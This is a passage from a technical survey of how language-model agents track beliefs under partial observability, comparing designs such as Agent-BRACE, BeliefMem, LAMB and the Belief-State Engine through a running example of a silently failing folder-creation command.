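In the folder example, the model's behavior depends on when it decides that the stage "create the folder" is complete. If it moves on to "move the files" after a silent failure, it is acting as if the folder exists, although this isn't written in its belief. If it stays in the first stage, it can see that it has already tried the create command, but not why the command failed. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, found that 20.06% of PABU's actions on ALFWorld retried something that had failed while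 the cause of the failure was still in place. An agent that lacks permission and keeps issuing the create command makes the same mistake.

### One label for each fact

A sentence such as "the folder exists" leaves out what else might be true. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-BRACE* that designs such as ABBEL and PABU reduce the belief to one best guess. This objection is too strong for ABBEL, since a model can write "either I have permission and the folder exists, or neither". But ABBEL's prompt doesn't ask for alternatives, so the model may leave them out.

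Agent-BRACE, released in May, uses two models. One writes a list of claims and labels each as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The other uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose an action. Singh and colleagues trained both models on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three kinds.

| Average success on three games | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
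|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Trained agent with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The graded labels seem to help, though on the cooking game the larger model did better with the full history (75.5%) than with Agent-BRACE (69.0%).

It is less clear that the labels are accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the truth, where lower is better. The agent's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. The paper describes this as well calibrated, but always answering 50% would score 0.25. Part of the problem is that the conversion counts "unknown" as a probability of 0, although between 54% and 68% of the claims with that label were true.

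Separate labels have a more basic limitation, which logicians know from the approximation by Son and Baral that marks each fluent as true, false or unknown. Tu, Son and Baral (2006), in *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, extend it and give rules for combined statements:

- "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false, and otherwise unknown.
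- "φ or ψ" is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise unknown.
- "Not φ" is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and otherwise unknown.

If E is unknown, these rules make even "the folder exists or it doesn't" unknown, although it holds in every state.

A list of labels represents every state that agrees with the known facts, as *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* explains. Suppose the agent initially knows that there is no folder. After a silent create command, P and E are either both true or both false, but a list that marks both as unknown represents all four combinations of their values.

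| | Set of possible states | One label per fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the silent create command | Both P and E, or neither | P unknown, E unknown |
| After a listing that shows Archive | Both P and E | P unknown, E true |
| Can the agent create a second folder there? | Yes | Unknown |

Agent-BRACE's seven labels have the same problem as these three. The model can raise "the folder exists" from "possible" to "confirmed", but the list doesn't show that "I have permission" should be raised too. The model could record this connection as a further claim, but Agent-BRACE's prompt asks for one line per distinct fact.

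Tu and colleagues let a designer add rules that hold in every state, for example that a window is exactly one of open, closed and locked. An agent that learns the window is neither open nor locked can then conclude that it is closed. But such a rule can't connect P and E, because before the create command the agent might have had permission while no folder existed. The connection comes instead from what the agent knew and did.

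The beliefs that Lidayan and colleagues reward in Combination Lock lose information in the same way. Their grader checks whether a belief gives the right set of possible digits for each position. Suppose the agent learns that the code contains a 5, but not in the first position. One of the other two positions must then hold a 5, but the separate sets show only that each could.

In return, the approximation makes planning easier. Planning with it is NP-complete, while planning with full sets of states is Σ₂P-complete, which complexity theorists believe to be harder. A planner that uses the approximation never accepts a plan that could fail, but it can miss plans that would work. Tu and colleagues report that missing plans was not much of a problem on existing benchmarks. A language model agent has less protection against plans that could fail, since it doesn't have to prove that its plan will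 work before acting.

### Keeping rival explanations

Suppose a service called API X times out several times. An agent that stores "API X failed" will avoid it from then on, and so never discover that it was only limiting requests for a while. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this a self-reinforcing error. Their system, BeliefMem, also from May, stores several candidate conclusions about the same matter, each with a probability p. When new evidence supports a candidate, its probability becomes:

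p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Δ is the language model's estimate of how strong the evidence is. If the evidence supports a rival instead, the candidate falls to 0.25, and BeliefMem archives the old value.

BeliefMem, using a memory of earlier runs, completed 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. Its lead was small on LoCoMo, which has questions about long conversations, with a score of 42.4 for overlap with the correct answers against 41.0 for the next best system. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept a single conclusion about each matter.

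The formula does not include how likely the evidence would be if the candidate were false. Suppose a tool prints "success" whether or not a folder exists. The first message might give "the folder exists" a probability of 0.9, and a second message with Δ = 0.9 would raise it to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. In a Bayes filter, neither message would change the probability, because both are equally likely either way. New candidates also start between 0.7 and 0.9, even when the evidence is weak, and the probabilities of rivals need not add up to 1. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

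BeliefMem's candidates are also about one matter at a time. To preserve the connection between P and E, each candidate has to cover both. But a list of complete candidates repeats everything they have in common, such as the contents of the budget and the names of the other folders. Ding and colleagues make this objection to text-based beliefs generally, and their October design, LAMB, stores the shared part once. Its belief consists of lists of numbers instead of text: one common part, eight hypotheses that encode only the differences, and a weight for each hypothesis. After every action, LAMB updates them as follows:

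1. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the response that the action actually got.
2. LAMB takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average over all eight. A positive score means that the hypothesis predicted the response better than most.
3. Learned functions adjust the common part and the hypotheses, using these scores for the hypotheses, and then compute new weights.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the benefit of complete hypotheses with a mug that is in either the cabinet or the sink. Two separate labels of 50%, one for each place, imply a 25% chance that the mug is in both and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Two complete hypotheses, one for each place, rule out both impossible cases. Similarly, one hypothesis could include both permission and a folder, and another could include neither. Eight hypotheses can't cover every combination of ten linked facts. But facts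 that vary independently don't need separate hypotheses, because each hypothesis can include its own uncertainty about them.

The table compares LAMB, which uses Qwen3-8B, with PABU and two full-history agents. Scores show the percentage of tasks completed on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the percentage of progress made on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LAMB | PABU | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, full history | Gemini 3 Flash, full history |
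|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 92.5 | 86.5 | 62.5 | 97.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.5 | 61.5 | 40.5 | 72.5 |
| BabyAI | 89.6 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| Crafter | 58.6 | 32.3 | 6.8 | 50.9 |

On ALFWorld, LAMB never retried a failed action without dealing with the cause. But the benchmark requires less memory than one might expect. When Ding and colleagues retrained LAMB without its hypotheses, it completed 86.0% of the tasks, and a version whose action model couldn't read the belief completed 80.0%. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable, since BeliefMem completed only 6.0% of ALFWorld tasks in Ding and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up and a limit of 30 actions.

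LAMB has two practical drawbacks. Its training requires the true state of the environment, which a simulator can provide but a user's computer usually can't. Also, people can't read its beliefs, and readability was a main reason for writing beliefs as text.

### Corrections, changes and unconfirmed actions

None of the five designs separates revision from update, so none has different procedures for "I was wrong about the folder" and "something has deleted the folder".

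| Design | When an observation contradicts the belief | After an action with no visible result |
|---|---|---|
| ABBEL | The model rewrites the belief as it sees fit | The belief contains whatever the model chooses to write |
| PABU | The model decides whether to save the observation and whether the stage has changed | The action joins the list of attempts if the stage stays the same |
| Agent-BRACE | The model replaces the claim | The belief model doesn't see the action |
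| BeliefMem | The old candidate falls to 0.25 | There is no special entry |
| LAMB | The hypotheses that predicted the observation better get higher scores | The hypotheses can differ on whether the action worked |

Agent-BRACE's belief model receives the goal, the old belief and the new observation, but not the action, so it lacks the information to distinguish correcting a mistaken belief from recording a change in the world. This rarely matters in a text adventure, because the game replies with something like "you open the door". But after a command that creates a folder without printing anything, nothing in the model's input would show that "there is no folder" is now false. A Bayes filter that skips the prediction step fails in the same way.

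BeliefMem's archive records that the agent once believed the folder was there, but not whether it ever was. LAMB comes closest to the formal theories. Like belief evolution, it uses the response to evaluate hypotheses about the situation before the action, then carries them forward. But it learns both steps as part of one network, and Ding and colleagues don't test whether it distinguishes correcting a mistaken belief from registering a change in the world.

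None of the designs routinely marks the effects of the agent's own actions as unconfirmed. PABU does this partly, by keeping the current stage open until the model judges it complete. In Agent-BRACE, "confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact on this turn, but a model could easily mistake a "success" message for such an observation. Adding a label such as "expected, not yet checked" would be a small change, provided that the belief model could also see the action. The text games used in most of these tests wouldn't show whether the label helps, because they generally report the effects of each action truthfully.

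### Keeping the history

An agent that keeps its full history can correct a bad inference later. If it wrongly concluded that the folder existed, it can reread the create command and its empty response. An agent that keeps only a written belief no longer has that evidence, or any record that the conclusion was uncertain. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, a language model had to identify which of four observations an agent had made eight steps earlier. It was right every time when it read the full history, but only 33% of the time when it read PABU's belief, compared with 25% for guessing.

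An agent can also keep both a written belief state and its full history. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents an agent that does this while searching the web to forecast yes-or-no questions. At each step it writes down a probability, the evidence for and against, and what it still needs to find out. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, writing beliefs raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (a change of −0.4).

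Murphy then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 new questions with the older history removed, leaving its latest belief and the last step. The score was 2.4 points higher without the history, but the 95% interval (−0.2 to 4.4) includes zero. A good written belief may therefore be enough for some tasks without the older history. But this agent only gathers information, so it never has to work out whether its own actions changed anything.

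The main argument against keeping the full history is that it uses more tokens. On ALFWorld, an untrained Qwen3-8B with the full history read about 297,000 tokens per task, compared with about 4,000 for LAMB, although the untrained model also took three times as many steps. A model that rereads its history may also repeat the same reasoning. DeepSeek R1 generated 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step when it worked from written beliefs, even though it had to write them.

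When the full history fits in the context window, adding a written belief to it seems safer than replacing the history with one. When it doesn't fit, the harness could store the history and let the agent look up old steps whenever an observation contradicts its belief. The model may still draw the wrong conclusion under either arrangement. In the folder example, the full history is enough to infer that the agent has permission if and only if the folder exists, but the model or an outside program still has to make that inference.

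## Belief states computed outside the model

A language model that writes its own belief state can leave out a possibility or misread an observation. A program running a Bayes filter avoids both mistakes if it has a correct description of what the actions do and what the observations mean. In several designs, a program therefore maintains the belief state or a description of the world, and the language model reads it and picks an action.

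### The Belief-State Engine

In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), Chattopadhayay and Halder describe an especially strict version, released in September. A designer gives the engine a list of possible states, their starting probabilities, and the POMDP's tables of transition and observation probabilities. At each step:

1. The engine takes the last action and observation and applies both steps of the Bayes filter.
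2. It writes out the states with their probabilities to four decimal places.
3. The language model reads this list and a fixed description of the task, and names one action. Each call starts afresh, so the model never sees earlier actions or observations.

In the folder example, after a create command and a "success" receipt, the model would read that the folder exists with probability 0.9741, but it would not see the receipt itself.

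Chattopadhayay and Halder state four axioms for an agent's internal state:

- **Recursive updating.** The new internal state depends only on the old one, the last action and the last observation.
- **Predictive sufficiency.** If two histories produce the same internal state, they also give the same probabilities for the hidden state and for the next observation after any action.
- **Probabilities.** The internal state is a probability distribution over the hidden states.
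- **Belief-based choice.** The history affects the agent's choice of action only through the internal state.

A full transcript satisfies the first two axioms but not the third. An agent that stores only the most probable state fails the second. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the exact Bayesian belief satisfies the first three, and that any internal state satisfying the first two contains at least as much information as that belief.

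The fourth axiom is the reason for hiding the history. If an agent lists the disk twice and only one listing shows Archive, the Bayes filter gives the same belief whichever listing came first, but a language model reading the transcript might give more weight to the latest one. A model that reads only the belief can't be influenced by the order. If the prompt also includes the history, the fourth axiom may fail and the proof no longer applies, though the agent wouldn't necessarily do worse. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test this by adding the last five actions and observations to the prompt, but didn't run the experiment.

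### A policy on beliefs can still be a bad one

A correct belief is a sufficient statistic, so an agent that has one can ignore the history and still choose optimally. But an agent that always takes the same action, whatever it believes, also satisfies all four axioms. Chattopadhayay and Halder write in their abstract that the engine and model together inherit "the Bellman optimality guarantees" of POMDP theory, but they acknowledge later that their theorem doesn't make the model's choices optimal.

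Their first test problem is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for finding the tiger. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. If the treasure is behind a door with probability p, opening that door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

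In the engine's design, the model is instructed to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. It then opens a door once 110p − 100 is greater than −1, or p > 0.9. Two readings that agree raise p to 0.97, so the model opens the door for an expected reward of 6.7. Listening once more would be worth about 7.1, even with the problem's discount of 5% per step, because a third matching reading raises p to 0.995. The rule depends only on the belief, but it still isn't optimal. The loss is small here, but the rule ignores the value of information, choosing to listen only when opening a door has a lower expected immediate reward.

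### Results on the Tiger problem

Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with two other agents over 40 episodes, all using GPT-4o. One kept a written belief and the other saw only the latest observation.

| | Engine | Written belief | Latest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the treasure | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Average number of listens | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average discounted reward | 3.06 | −12.00 | −12.00 |
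| 95% interval | −4.41 to 8.24 | −25.75 to 1.75 | −25.75 to 1.75 |

The agent with the written belief opened a door on its first turn in every episode, so it never had to update that belief. The result suggests that GPT-4o is more cautious when it sees explicit probabilities, but it provides little evidence of how well a model tracks a belief in text. The result is also uncertain, because in a separate batch of 25 episodes with the same settings, the engine's agent found the treasure only 21 times (84%).

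The abstract also lists two classical planners, QMDP and POMCP, among the methods compared, but according to the results section, they were not run because the budget was too small. This is a serious gap because a classical planner can choose the action itself, given the rewards and the tables the engine already needs. The calculation is easy for a problem with two hidden states. Without a comparison with these planners, it is unclear what the language model contributes.

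The second test was a simulated network attack with 64 hidden states. The written-belief agent had the highest average reward (7.87, against −2.80 for the engine), but the intervals overlapped widely.

Neither test required an agent to track the effects of its own actions. Opening a door ends a Tiger episode, and no action in the network simulation changes the hidden state, because the researchers hadn't implemented those effects. Removing the prediction step therefore made no clear difference in either test, although it would ruin the agent's beliefs in the folder example. The step is easy to leave out by mistake, as an earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's own algorithm did.

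### Keeping a symbolic description

Other designs store a description of the world instead of probabilities. *Statler*, an early example by Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023), used two prompted language models to control a robot arm. One read a structured description of the objects and wrote code to move them, and the other rewrote the description after each command.

In one task, clean blocks became dirty when they touched dirty ones, and the robot couldn't see the dirt. Statler completed 8 of 20 episodes, while two agents without a stored description completed none. Its errors included making up whether a block was clean and assuming that a block becomes dirty whenever another is placed on top of it. In the example prompts, the model that updates the description receives the command but not the result. If the robot had dropped a block, the description would still have shown it in the intended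 place. Similarly, an agent might record that a folder exists because it issued a create command.

Many later systems have a language model write the description in PDDL, a standard planning language, and leave the planning to an ordinary program. A PDDL domain file gives each action's preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the facts and the goal. In standard PDDL, any fact missing from the problem file counts as false. If the file doesn't mention an Archive folder, the planner therefore treats the folder as nonexistent, even though the agent may not have looked for it.

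*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning with incomplete information. Cautious agents planned only with facts they had observed, while bolder ones guessed the missing facts. Their success rates were similar, but the bolder agents had many more failed attempts on a task that involved finding a coin in a set of rooms. When the researchers supplied accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time, the bolder agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious ones. But the bolder agents that wrote PDDL treated the statistics almost as facts. An agent that handled a command's success rate this way would plan as if a command that works 95% of the time always worked.

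A designer can also make the facts in a planning file describe what the agent knows, so that a plan can include making observations. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) does this for robots, but its planning model assumes that observations are exactly correct and that the robot never loses information through its actions or the passage of time. Lakemeyer and Levesque's example of a robot backing away from a wall violates the second assumption.

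Some work uses the formal languages that logicians developed for reasoning about actions. *LLM+AL* (2025) connects language models to action languages, the family that includes Lobo and colleagues' A_k, and reports that writing the action descriptions automatically remains a significant challenge. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) builds on the situation calculus and ConGolog, a relative of Golog, but it aims to produce simpler versions of existing domains. In epistemic planning, Thielscher and Son mention work that uses language models to plan conversations around what a user believes.

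### Action models written as programs

A program can express probabilities, which standard PDDL can't. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and correct four short programs, for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards. A particle filter tracked the belief, and a planner chose the actions without the language model.

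The system started from ten human demonstrations and revised its programs after each attempt. It matched or beat the other learning methods on every simulated task, and it beat a language model that was asked directly for each action. When it learned only from the demonstrations, it could walk into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava was deadly. Records of successful file operations would have the same gap, since they contain no failed create commands.

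Curtis and colleagues scored a program by the share of recorded events to which it gave a nonzero probability. A program in which a create command fails 5% of the time therefore gets the same score as one in which it fails half the time. They report that the resulting distributions were sometimes too broad, which made the agent less efficient.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), a language model wrote a simulator for each of ten games. Five of the games had hidden information, and for those the model also wrote a function that proposes a complete history of the game, including hidden moves and shuffled cards. The function is tested by replaying the proposed history in the simulator. If the replay doesn't produce the observations the player actually had, the model has to correct the code.

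A history that passes the test is possible under the simulator's rules, but the test doesn't measure how probable it is. In this respect, the method is closer to keeping a set of accessible situations than to a Bayes filter. In nine of the ten games, the approach matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves directly.

### What generated models get wrong

The evidence is better on the kinds of errors than on their frequency. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors from failed runs in which o3-mini wrote PDDL files for household tasks. Most of the errors that appeared during simulation were missing or wrong preconditions or effects, such as letting an agent put down an object it wasn't holding. Many caused no trouble until later in a run, and some were present even in successful runs. The model also sometimes erased a room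 by overwriting the problem file instead of adding to it. Huang and colleagues found a similar error, in which a model failed to update the agent's own location.

Asking a language model to review the files may not help much. In a preliminary test for *Text2World* (2025), a model was right 55% of the time when judging whether planning domains contained semantic errors, barely better than guessing. Current models are probably better at this.

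Testing can also miss a rare but important rule. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), Aguilar Martín studied a board game with a tiebreak that decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A simulator written by GPT-5.4 could omit the tiebreak and still pass every test if no game in the random sample was decided by it. A player using a hand-built equivalent won 40.4% of its games against a player with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both players had the correct rules.

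If a rule matters in a fraction r of test runs, the probability that it matters in none of N independent runs is (1 − r)^N. For example, if a create command fails silently in 1% of runs, the chance of never seeing the failure is 37% in 100 test runs and under 1% in 500.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the models correctly coded the rules they were told but didn't infer the missing one. More examples didn't help, even when they were chosen to show the missing rule.

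Errors about observations are harder still to catch, because a test that compares states before and after an action doesn't check what the agent sees. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, a model that wasn't given the rule about what players can see wrote a simulator that correctly predicted the result of every tested move but gave players the right observation only 2% of the time. A simulator of the folder example could similarly predict when the command creates a folder but not when it prints "success".

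### Reading the state before a write

A program can avoid much of this modelling by reading the actual state just before an action that would change it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) tested such checks on simulated airline customer service. The agent was given rules, such as which bookings customers could cancel, but its tools didn't enforce them. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

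In these failures, the tools did what the agent asked, but the airline's rules forbade it, whereas in a silent failure of mkdir the tool doesn't do what was asked. Reading the database beforehand can prevent these failures, because the rules depend on facts stored there.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks that could block a change and tell the agent why. Over 250 runs with and without them, the checks raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repetition. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

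To audit the checks, they compared each blocked change with the correct solution to the task.

| The check blocks | Changes blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Changing baggage against the rules | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Most of the gain came from the cancellation check. In one task, a user gave false information to get a cancellation. Because the check read the booking instead of relying on what the user said, the agents with checks refused in all 16 runs reported for each group, while those without refused at most once. The baggage check was wrong nearly every time it blocked something, which shows that a few lines of ordinary code can also contain a bad action model.

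Even when a check correctly blocks an action, the agent may not find another way. In one task the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times. The checks didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules. Because Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks, the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

In the folder example, a check of this kind would need the move command's precondition, but no estimate of how often folder creation fails.

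### Who supplies the action model?

The main objection to the Belief-State Engine is that someone has to supply its tables, including the ways each action can fail. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the engine's guarantees depend on these tables being right. Suppose the tables say that creating a folder always works if the agent has permission, and that a listing misses an existing folder 2% of the time. The agent is known to have permission, but the disk is full.

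After the create command, the engine assigns probability 1 to the Archive folder existing, so no later listing can lower it. The engine flags an observation only if the tables rule it out, and these tables allow for faulty listings, so it gives no warning. A language model that could read ten listings without Archive would probably detect a problem, but this one receives only the belief. Hiding the history keeps the agent from misreading it, but also from noticing that the tables are wrong.

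The tables could be learned. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest treating unknown failure rates as part of the hidden state so that the filter estimates them too, though this takes much more computation. Curtis and colleagues' method needs the true states after each attempt, which are hard to get for a robot but often easy to get on a computer, where a harness can inspect the disk after every command. It also needs a person to decide which facts make up a state. Lehrach and colleagues propose a way to learn without seeing the hidden states, by keeping only the tests that compare replayed observations with real ones. But many different simulators might pass those tests.

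Another reply is to build the world model from a language model's general knowledge when the agent needs it. In *Grounded in Imagination* (2026), Li, Weng and colleagues object that hand-specified models have to be rebuilt for unforeseen rules and actors. In their system, BeliefAct, a language model writes questions such as "Where is the bottle of face cream?", gives each possible answer a probability, and lists an action that would test the answer and what that action should reveal. BeliefAct succeeded on 86.7% of 240 simulated household episodes. On tasks where something other than the agent moved the objects, it took 44.1 rounds on average, compared with 53.1 for HUME, which combines a language model's hypotheses with a hand-written planning domain.

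However, BeliefAct's language model also adjusts the probabilities, so it can make the same mistakes as other agents with written beliefs. A designer could instead have the model list the ways a command might fail and leave the arithmetic to a filter. The list doesn't have to be complete if it includes "fails for an unknown reason", as Claßen and Delgrande's outcomes can. In the full-disk example, if that outcome had a probability of 1%, two listings without Archive would raise the probability that the folder is missing to 96%.

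The remaining reply is that the agent can sense more often. An agent that lists the disk after every create command can find out whether it can move the files without knowing how often the command fails or why. But it needs to know why the command failed to decide whether to try again or ask for permission. Some effects can't be checked, such as whether a message reached someone through a service that doesn't confirm delivery. For those, the agent still depends on an estimate of how often the action fails.
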